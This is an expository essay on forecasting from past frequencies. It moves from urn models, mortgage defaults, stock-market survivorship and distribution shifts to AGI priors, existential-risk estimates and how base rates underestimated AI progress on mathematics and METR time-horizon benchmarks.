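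Deutsch objects that every white ball reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge, especially fundamental knowledge, protects people from dangers they haven't yet met. A germ that could have ended one civilisation may be only a nuisance to one with vaccines.

An urn of ten balls, two of them black, shows how much this matters. The table gives the chance that the next ball is black, after a run of white ones, under three different rules:

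| White balls drawn so far | Each ball goes back in | Balls stay out | Balls stay out, and every second white ball turns a black one white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 33% | 0% |

After four draws, the past frequency of black balls is zero under every rule, but the real chance could be 0%, 20% or 33%. The forecaster can't tell from the count which rule applies.

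The real urn is probably so large that removing a few white balls hardly matters. A greater worry is that inventions add black balls as well as remove them. Research on viruses leads to vaccines, but someone may also learn from it how to make a more dangerous virus. Whether knowledge makes people safer overall depends on which effect is larger, which could vary by field and decade.

Deutsch supports his side with history. He says that several other human species could create knowledge, and all died out. He adds that earlier civilisations fell when a little more knowledge of hygiene, farming or irrigation could have saved them, and that none fell because it had created too much scientific knowledge. Bostrom largely agrees about the record, though he mentions that the people of Easter Island may have helped to ruin themselves by cutting down their forests.

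Deutsch distrusts frequencies but relies rather heavily on this one, though partly to answer people who do trust them. It is weak evidence about the present, because most of those civilisations couldn't have destroyed themselves with science and so aren't a good reference class for one that has nuclear weapons.

### Mortgages before 2008

People can exploit statistics by changing the population that the statistics describe. Nobody does this with inventions, but American mortgage lenders did something close to it in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled thousands of home loans together and sold investors the right to the repayments. Investors and rating agencies judged the risk of each bundle using statistical models they had fitted to the defaults of earlier borrowers.

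Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig studied how this affected lending in *The Failure of Models that Predict Failure* (abstract reposted by Jovanovich, 2011). They used data from 1997 to 2006 on subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records. As lenders sold more of their loans, they increasingly set interest rates using only the facts they reported to investors and ignored other signs of whether a borrower would repay. Models fitted to the earlier loans then predicted too few defaults.

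Suppose half the applicants with a certain credit score have steady jobs and 8% of them default, while the other half have unsteady jobs and 24% default. A bank that keeps its loans asks about jobs and lends only to the first group, so the recorded default rate for this score is 8%. The bank then starts selling its loans to investors, who see the score but not the jobs and pay the same price for any loan with that score. The bank now has no reason to ask about jobs, so it lends to both groups, and the default rate doubles to 16%. Although no borrower has become less reliable, the 8% rate stopped being accurate because investors relied on it to price loans.

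Economists call this a case of the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that patterns in past data can break down when a new policy gives people a reason to behave differently.

House prices also made the old default rates misleading. While prices were rising, a borrower who couldn't pay could sell the house or take out a bigger loan against it, so few of them defaulted. Low default rates encouraged more lending, which helped push prices up further. When prices fell, by about 27% nationally between 2006 and 2012, borrowers everywhere lost both options at once.

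This was disastrous for the securities that were supposed to be safest. Investors in the top slice of a bundle lost money only after defaults had used up the lower slices. Imagine a bundle of 100 loans, each with an 8% chance of default, and a top slice that loses money if more than 20 loans default. If defaults are independent, the chance of this is about 1 in 27,000. But suppose there is a 90% chance of a good housing market, in which 5% of borrowers default, and a 10% chance of a bad one, in which 35% do. The average chance of default is still 8%, but the top slice now has about a 1 in 10 chance of losing money. A forecaster with data only from good years couldn't tell these two cases apart.

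Actual ratings were wrong on a similar scale. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that the rating agency Standard & Poor's gave its top-rated collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which were built from slices of other bundles of debt, a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. About 28% of them defaulted.

The way rating agencies were organised also played a part. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) draws on 87 interviews, mostly with people from the industry, to study how they valued these products. Separate groups within the agencies assessed mortgage bundles and CDOs, so the agencies evaluated a CDO made of mortgage slices in two stages. Banks built a great many CDOs to profit from the difference between the two groups' methods.

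People still disagree about how much of the failure came from acting on the frequencies. In the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Markets are Anti-Inductive* (2009), one person argued that the models had been wrong from the start, since truly independent defaults wouldn't have become linked because investors believed they were independent. Another replied that firms that lose money on mortgage securities also employ people with mortgages, so one bad bet can lead to further defaults.

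Foote, Gerardi and Willen think the main error was the belief that house prices wouldn't fall. They think financial innovation explains this belief no better than it explains the Dutch tulip bubble. They cite a 2005 estimate by analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers that subprime loans would lose about 17% if house prices fell by 5% a year for three years. That forecast was reasonable, but the analysts gave such a fall only a 5% chance. Loose lending can explain why the models underestimated defaults even before the crash. Losses as large as those of 2008 also required the fall in prices, which few people expected because nothing like it had happened since the 1930s.

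### Stock markets that closed

Forecasts of share returns usually start from a long record, and the longest and best records come from countries whose markets never closed. In 1999 Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann published data on 39 stock markets from 1921 to 1996, including several that war or revolution had interrupted. Leaving out dividends, American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. Over 75 years, $1 grows to about $23.50 at the American rate and about $1.80 at the median rate.

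Suppose every market grows by 5% a year while it is open, but has a 10% chance each decade of closing and wiping out its investors. About 35% of markets will survive a century. Anyone who studies one of these survivors will find a return of 5% a year and no closures in ten decades, but an investor at the start should have expected only about 3.9% a year. More years of data from the same market won't correct this overestimate, because a market that has closed isn't there to study.

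For American investors, the correction may be smaller than the comparison with the median suggests. When Jorion and Goetzmann weighted countries by the size of their economies, the average was about 4%, because the United States is so large. Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton later included dividends and found a much narrower gap between the United States and the rest of the world. But an investor in 1921 didn't know that the United States would do so well.

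People would find no past extinction of their own species whether the risk had been tiny or large, so an unbroken run of white balls is less reassuring than it looks. Deutsch's extinct human species are useful evidence because we can still count those failures.

### Bad luck or a new distribution

When a forecast fails badly, the forecaster has to decide whether the old frequencies still apply. In *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting* (2014), Hendry and Mizon distinguish three reasons an outcome may be unpredictable. The commuter's train can illustrate all three.

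Some mornings the train is a few minutes late for no reason anyone could have discovered beforehand. Hendry and Mizon call this intrinsic unpredictability. The outcome is a draw from a known distribution, like a roll of dice, and no available information predicts it better than the overall frequencies do.

Once every few years, a tree falls on the line and the train is five hours late. This is an example of instance unpredictability, in which the distribution of delays stays the same and includes rare extremes, but nobody knows when the next extreme delay will come or how bad it will be.

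Then the company changes the timetable without telling anyone. This is extrinsic unpredictability, where the distribution itself shifts at an unexpected time. Probabilities calculated from the old record are now wrong for every morning, even ordinary ones.

A freak event, such as a fallen tree, and a lasting shift, such as a new timetable, may look the same on the first day. But the day after a freak event is probably normal, while after a shift the surprises continue. For any distribution with a finite variance, the chance of a value ten or more standard deviations from the mean is at most 1 in 100. If values are independent, the chance of two such values in a row is at most 1 in 10,000. Hendry and Mizon write that "flocks of 'Black Swans' are improbable", so a forecaster who sees several extreme values in a row should suspect that the distribution has changed.

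British unemployment has shifted like this several times. *Why DSGEs crash during crises*, Hendry and Mizon's VoxEU summary of their argument, divides 1860 to 2011 into four periods. Unemployment rose and fell with the business cycle until 1914, was much higher between the wars, stayed historically low from the Second World War until 1979, and was higher and more persistent after that. An average over all 150 years would have been a poor forecast in most of those years.

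Using changes in a quantity instead of its level often helps, as it did with technology costs. Hendry and Mizon note that the average age at death in rich countries has roughly doubled since the Middle Ages, but has risen steadily since 1860, by about "a weekend a week", apart from the First World War and the influenza that followed. But the rate of change can shift too. Income per person grew by a fraction of 1% a year until the Industrial Revolution and now grows by about 2% a year in rich countries.

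Forecasts that restart from the latest values also recover faster. Hendry and Mizon tested this on Japanese exports, which collapsed in the 2008 recession. A standard model kept predicting too much while exports fell and too little while they rebounded. A cruder version took the latest value and added most of its latest change. Its typical error over three years was about a fifth smaller, though it overshot at the turning points.

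### What a shift does to Samuelson's proof

Samuelson's proof that prices are a martingale uses the law of iterated expectations, under which the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts equals today's forecast. Hendry and Mizon argue that this equality can fail if the distribution shifts between the two forecasts.

VoxEU uses a coin as an example. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the coin lands heads on Friday. On Monday the coin is fair, so the contract costs 50 cents, and traders expect the same price on Tuesday. Overnight someone swaps the coin for one that lands heads 60% of the time. When traders find out, the price rises to 60 cents. Their calculation on Monday left out this rise because it averaged only over possible outcomes for the old coin.

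Hendry and Mizon's *On the Mathematical Basis of Inter-temporal Optimization* (2010) traces the failure to a step in the proof. An expectation involves three dates: when the outcome happens, when the forecaster's information ends, and when the probabilities apply, which textbooks usually leave out. The proof multiplies the probability of each piece of news by the probability of each outcome given that news. If the first probability comes from today's distribution and the second from tomorrow's, their product isn't the joint probability on either day, and the averages no longer match.

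In their simplest case, only the mean shifts, and the change in the forecast is

change = ν + (μ(t+1) − μ(t))

Here ν (nu) is the effect of ordinary news, which averages zero, and μ (mu) is the mean of the distribution on each date. The part in brackets need not average zero.

The best forecast under the old probabilities may therefore not be the best in practice. If the mean jumps by 10, adding any amount between 0 and 20 to that forecast reduces its average squared error, but nobody knows beforehand whether to add or subtract.

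So the proof for share prices works only if no unanticipated shift occurs. If one does, the surprises may be mostly good or mostly bad, as in Frydman and Goldberg's dividend example.

Prices can remain very hard to predict in such a market, but that is not evidence that the market uses information well. Hendry (2011), in an earlier paper with the same title as the 2014 one, compares this with the oxygen tank explosion on Apollo 13, which nobody predicted but which was not efficient. Shafer's argument that traders remove easy profits is less exposed to this problem because it does not rely on a distribution that could shift.

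Traders could give the shift a probability. If they think on Monday that there is a 10% chance of a swap, the contract is worth 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 60 = 51 cents, and the law of iterated expectations holds again for this wider set of possibilities. Economists already do something like this with models whose parameters change over time, as *Reply to Hendry and Mizon*, a blog post about the VoxEU article, points out.

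Hendry doubts that anyone could write down a distribution covering every possible break, because there are "too many future unknown unknowns". This is close to Popper's argument about future knowledge. Hendry also claims that nobody in such a setting can form prior distributions, the probabilities a Bayesian starts from. The statistician Andrew Gelman objected to this second claim in *Philosophy of Bayesian statistics* (2012).

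Gelman is right that people can form priors about shifts, but how good those priors are depends on how often the quantity has shifted before. British unemployment has shifted often enough to suggest roughly how large the next shift might be. For something that has shifted only once, or never, the prior is mostly a guess.

### Events that have never happened

If something has never happened, its past frequency is zero. Taken literally as a forecast, this would mean that it never will. In the 18th century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to avoid this conclusion. Suppose an event has happened s times in n trials, and that before the first trial every value of its chance between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession says that the chance of its happening next time is

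(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula can be derived by rolling balls on a table, a device that Thomas Bayes used:

1. Roll a ball that is equally likely to stop anywhere between the left and right edges. Its distance from the left edge, as a fraction of the table's width, is the unknown chance.
2. Roll another ball for each trial. If it stops to the left of the first ball, the trial is a success.
3. After n trials there are n + 1 balls on the table, with n + 2 gaps between and around them. If s trials succeeded, s balls lie to the left of the first one, and so do s + 1 of the gaps.
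4. Roll one more ball. To someone who knows only the order of the balls, it is equally likely to stop in any gap. The chance that it stops to the left of the first ball is therefore (s + 1)/(n + 2).

For the commuter with 12 late trains in 60 mornings, the rule gives 13/62, or 21%, close to the past frequency of 20%. The rule matters much more when s is zero. After 60 mornings without a late train, it gives a 1/62 chance that the next train will be late, while the past frequency gives zero.

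Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Assuming 5,000 years of recorded mornings, he put the odds that the sun would rise again at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds were far higher for anyone who understood why the sun rises. Deutsch would presumably agree, since he thinks the bare count lacks an explanation.

A train journey is an obvious trial, but history doesn't divide itself into trials. Someone has to choose whether to count months, years or decades. If n periods have passed without the event, the rule gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) that it will happen at least once in the next m. The table applies this to 60-year stretches:

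| Length of one trial | Chance in the first 60 years, before any record | Chance in the next 60 years, after 60 without the event |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 50% | 33% |
| 10 years | 86% | 46% |
| 1 year | 98% | 50% |
| 1 month | 99.9% | 50% |

The left-hand column shows why the unit matters. The rule always gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, so a forecaster who counts in months assumes the event was almost certain to happen early on. A long record weakens the effect of this assumption but doesn't remove it.

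When an event has never happened, near misses can still provide evidence of how likely it was, though people may interpret them differently. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, but Bostrom cites a study of close calls which estimated that they had less than a 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also notes that the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the probability of such a war was low throughout.

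### Davidson's priors for AI

In 2021 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a modified rule of succession to estimate when people might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He asked what a forecaster should believe before looking at how well AI research was going, given only that people had been trying since 1956 without success.

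Laplace's rule works badly here. If each year is a trial, a forecaster in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson replaced the 50% with a much smaller starting chance, 1/k. After n years without success, the chance for the next year becomes

1 / (k + n)

Laplace's rule for an event that has never happened is the version with k = 2. To choose k, Davidson looked at how often researchers had achieved comparable things, including how quickly mathematicians had settled notable conjectures, a rate that AI has since changed. He thought a starting chance of about 1 in 300 a year was reasonable, and that anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 was defensible. With 64 years of failure by the end of 2020, the formula gives these chances of AGI by the end of 2036:

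| Starting chance per year | Chance of AGI in 2021–2036 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

The 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, so the result depends almost entirely on the choice of k.

A forecast based on past frequencies also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson tried counting research effort and computing power instead of years. If effort grows by 10% a year, people will put more than three times as much work into AI in the next 16 years as in the previous 64, so a forecaster who counts effort will expect success sooner than one who counts years. Combining several approaches, Davidson estimated about an 8% chance of success by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

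Davidson called these priors "semi-informative". They give a forecaster a starting point, and they show that decades of failure are weak evidence against success soon. But Davidson deliberately left out most of what people know about AI. A forecaster who stops at the prior therefore ignores relevant evidence, as does one who keeps the 90% estimate after hearing about the professor's broken leg.

### One chance in six

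In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that humanity has about a one-in-six chance of suffering an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent loss of its potential) in the next hundred years. He says the figure is imprecise but should be the right order of magnitude. It already allows for the efforts people will make as the dangers grow.

Only a small part of this estimate resembles a base rate, although Walker used that term for the whole estimate in his interview with Deutsch. Ord puts the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 a century. That risk can be estimated from a record, because humans have survived such dangers for some 2,000 centuries. Most of the one in six comes from dangers with hardly any record, chiefly AI, at 1 in 10, and engineered pandemics, at 1 in 30. These figures are Ord's judgement after weighing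 the arguments.

Deutsch says such probabilities should "absolutely not" guide decisions about which risks to tackle, unless a good explanation supplies them. He had read only part of the book, but thought much of it was good argument that didn't need the probabilities. He also thought people often express arguments as probabilities to make them look stronger.

Ord gives numbers anyway because he thinks the alternatives are worse. One reader may take "a serious risk" to mean 1% and another 30%, and neither will notice that they disagree. People who refuse to state a probability still have to decide how much to spend on preventing pandemics or making AI safe, and in doing so they will treat the risk as large or small.

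A stated number is also easier to criticise, which followers of Popper should value. Changing Ord's figure for the risk from AI from 1 in 10 to 1 in 30 lowers his total from about 1 in 6 to about 1 in 10, and changing it to 1 in 3 raises the total to about 2 in 5. His estimate therefore depends largely on one figure that no past frequency supports, which would be harder to see if he had written only that the danger was grave.

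Deutsch's worry remains reasonable, because people often repeat "one in six" without the explanation that came with it. It sounds like the chance of rolling a six, but nobody can check Ord's number through repeated trials, as they could with a die, because there will be only one such century. A safe century would be weak evidence against the estimate, since its probability is about 83% if the risk is 1 in 6 and 99% if the risk is 1 in 100.

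## Have forecasts from past rates kept up with AI?

Forecasts based on past rates have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The least accurate ones relied on how often people had solved a certain kind of problem. Forecasts that extended a growth rate did better because they allowed for improvement, but by 2026 AI had progressed faster than several of these predicted too.

### Open problems in mathematics

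Mathematical conjectures are a convenient test because people usually know when each one was posed and when it was settled, if it has been. Bergal's 2020 study for the research group AI Impacts, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, used conjectures that the group had found on Wikipedia. Averaging the waiting times of only the solved ones would make the typical wait look too short, because the slowest problems are still open. The study instead used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which calculates the share of conjectures open at each age that stayed open for another year. For example, it calculates how many of those still open after 50 years were also open after 51. Multiplying these shares together up to a given age gives the proportion still open at that age.

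The results closely fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which implies a yearly chance of solution of

1 − 2^(−1/117) = 0.59%

On such a curve, a new conjecture has the same chance of being resolved in a given year as one that has been open for a century. The years are therefore exchangeable, and 0.59% is the simplest kind of base rate. Davidson used evidence like this when he chose his priors for AGI.

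Bergal gives several reasons to distrust the figure. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it, which would make the figure too high. But conjectures may become famous because they are hard, which would make the figure too low.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 math papers by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups of results. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) adds that each result solved an open problem or made substantial progress on one, and that nearly all came from a single AI agent given a single prompt.

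At the old rate, mathematicians would solve about 24 of 4,000 open problems in a year and would need more than 16 years to solve 372. If only half of OpenAI's results were full solutions, the figure would still be 8 years.

The comparison is rough because the problems were different. Few of the 4,000 can have been as famous as the conjectures on Wikipedia, and many may have stayed open only because nobody had worked on them much. If such problems normally had a 5% chance of being solved each year, 372 results would equal less than two years of ordinary progress. But the old rate reflects a year's work by all the world's mathematicians, while OpenAI's results came from one model that tried most problems only once.

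A list fixed in advance is a fairer test. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize problems. At 0.59% a year, mathematicians would be expected to solve about one of the seven by the end of 2024, and they had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. By November 2026 the count was three, according to *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The two new solutions were to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. At the old rate, the chance of solving at least two of the remaining six problems in two years was about 1 in 500.

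On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. He made the proof with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had checked that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved that statement, and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

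That proof alone would be weak evidence against the old rate, under which about 37% of conjectures stay open for 167 years and any of those could be solved in the next year. The number of solutions in so short a time is much stronger evidence. The solutions also took very different amounts of effort. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's results. A forecaster who counts attempts would put these in different reference classes.

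Four Millennium problems are still open, including P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. The success rate of the last two years is a poor forecast for those four, because AI companies have presumably tried them and failed. OpenAI's model also failed to solve most of the 4,000 problems it attempted.

Some people predicted, without using past rates, that computers would change mathematics. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes an old prediction by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that computers would "completely revolutionize" pure research within the next century. Gowers reasoned from what computers might learn to do, and he was right about the direction, though a century is a long window. Later judgements could be worse. After AI had begun solving some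 of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, Scientific American still reported that AI was nowhere near solving major open problems.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, who had excellent records on earlier questions. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

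Four of these questions concerned AI. Three were about the tests MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
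|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes in the table are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because language models improved at all kinds of tasks together. A forecaster who underestimated that general improvement would be wrong on every question. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the specialists' forecasts a chance of about 1 in 500.

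The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so their errors on AI weren't due to a general reluctance to believe in new technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and specialists expected 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000.

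Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The no-change rule failed on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose sharply, so its good overall record is no reason to use it for AI.

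Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants spent four months exchanging arguments, with incentives to share their best ones, but neither side persuaded the other much. The specialists were more worried about AI in the long run and gave higher probabilities to the rapid progress that followed. But among all participants, accuracy on the settled questions was almost uncorrelated with views about long-term risk.

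More recent forecasts have also been too low. According to gentic.news, Anthropic's Claude Mythos passed the level that superforecasters had expected for the end of 2026, months early, on a popular measure of AI ability from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizon expresses an AI model's ability as the length of task it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the calculation goes as follows:

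1. Experienced professionals attempt software tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate.
2. The AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve has roughly the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b × (log h − log t)

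Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs, not how long the model works. When the model finishes a task, it is usually several times faster than a person.

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals has a logarithm that rises steadily, so this is the same sort of forecast as those for technology costs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the estimate with more tasks:

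| Models used | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The choice of starting year therefore affects the forecast more than the choice of tasks. A forecaster who used the whole record would have predicted about a fifth as much growth in the next year as one who used only the models since 2024. But the shorter record contained few models, and its faster growth could have been temporary.

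At first the slower trend held up reasonably well. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have produced a horizon of eight hours by then. The horizon of OpenAI's newly released GPT-5 was a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the historical 210 days, but there had been no large jump.

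The models of early 2026 were well above the trend line. When METR first published the trend, the best model had a horizon of about one hour. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 3.3 hours a year later. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, roughly a year ahead of schedule. The 95% range for that estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its low end was above the forecast.

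Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, published forecasts on 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that she raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. She gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours. By early February, Opus 4.6 had already achieved more than half of the year's expected growth, measured in doublings.

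After that, the measure itself began to fail. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos and warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. The test had only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for just five. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

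In November METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an attempt to measure abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work called for judgement. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

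A smaller test shows how quickly an extrapolation can fail. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured what models can do without writing out their reasoning first. From data covering 2019 to April 2026, the researchers had predicted a horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared within months, and they estimated its horizon at 15 to 40 minutes. That figure is also rough, because the model was close to the limit of their tasks.

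### Is the growth in the measurements real?

The time horizon may not mean the same thing at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

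The best models crossed the easy stretch between early 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and early 2025. Some of the apparent acceleration in those years may come from the measure. But Fithian found that difficulty rose fairly steadily for tasks longer than 30 minutes, so the measure can't explain why progress stayed fast afterwards.

Errors in the human times matter less. If every task took people twice as long as METR assumed, every model's horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis, allowing for uncertain times and for people who failed. Plausible errors could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The growth rate could still be biased if METR hired stronger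 people for harder tasks.

### Tests for a break

The most direct test for a break in the trend comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The measurement METR could publish is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score had been rising about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

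Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader using the name dprkay drew different lines through the published points. One version that fits well has a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. METR argues against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration is harder to rule out.

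One year of data could hardly distinguish a doubling of the growth rate from a jump followed by a smaller increase in the rate, especially with only a handful of models. Suppose a score had been rising by 10 points a year. If the rate doubles, the old trend is 10 points too low after one year and 30 too low after three. If the score instead jumps by 5 points and then rises by 16.3 a year, the old trend is about 11 points too low after one year and 24 after three.

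A forecaster also needs to know whether the faster rate will last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted early in 2026 that growth would slow that year or the next. Companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, but they could not keep up that pace once reinforcement learning took up a large part of their computing budgets.

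Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the acceleration could instead build on itself. She starts with how much faster the researchers must have become. Progress comes partly from more computing power for training and partly from better methods. If each had contributed half and computing power kept growing at its old pace, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Improving methods requires both research work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the pace of improvement without more computing power takes nine times (3²) as much work.

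Allowing for uncertainty in these steps, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, but such reports are unreliable. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updates strongly towards AI being able to take over AI research sooner than he had thought. He updates only moderately towards progress then continuing to accelerate, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down. A doubling of speed so far shows that this shortage hasn't yet been decisive, but the next doubling may be harder.

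### Growth rates against counts

For AI, extending a growth rate has worked better than counting past events. The conjecture rate may have been too low by a factor of ten or more, though this number is uncertain because of how the problems were selected. METR's original trend was about a year behind after one year, which is a large error, but the forecast was still useful. In March 2025, a forecaster using the trend would have expected AI to complete tasks lasting several hours by early 2026, even though the count of such tasks AI had completed was still zero.

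This is partly because METR's growth rate, like the trends in technology costs, already included some of the effects of new discoveries. The rate of solving conjectures came from centuries in which humans did nearly all the work, so the past cases didn't cover AI models doing mathematics. A rate per hour of effort might have predicted better than a rate per year, but nobody knew how to compare an hour of a model's work with an hour of a mathematician's.

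The sample is too small to support a general rule. There are many AI benchmarks, but progress on nearly all of them depends on the same companies, chips and training methods, so they provide few independent tests. People also tend to publish and discuss trends that are rising quickly. The tournament's questions on hydrogen and carbon capture help correct for this, because expectations of rapid improvement in those technologies were much too high.

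### Will adoption keep to its old pace?

AI capabilities may grow faster than expected and still change the economy slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of products that use them, and both from changes in how people and organisations work. They expect those changes to take decades, as they did with earlier general-purpose technologies.

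Their main example is electricity. American factories gained little from it for about forty years after the first power stations opened, because owners just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories to give each machine its own motor, retrained workers and reorganised production. The essay gives a reason why the old pace should continue, which is what Deutsch asks of anyone who relies on a base rate. But the reference class is small, since only a few technologies have affected as much of the economy as electricity did.

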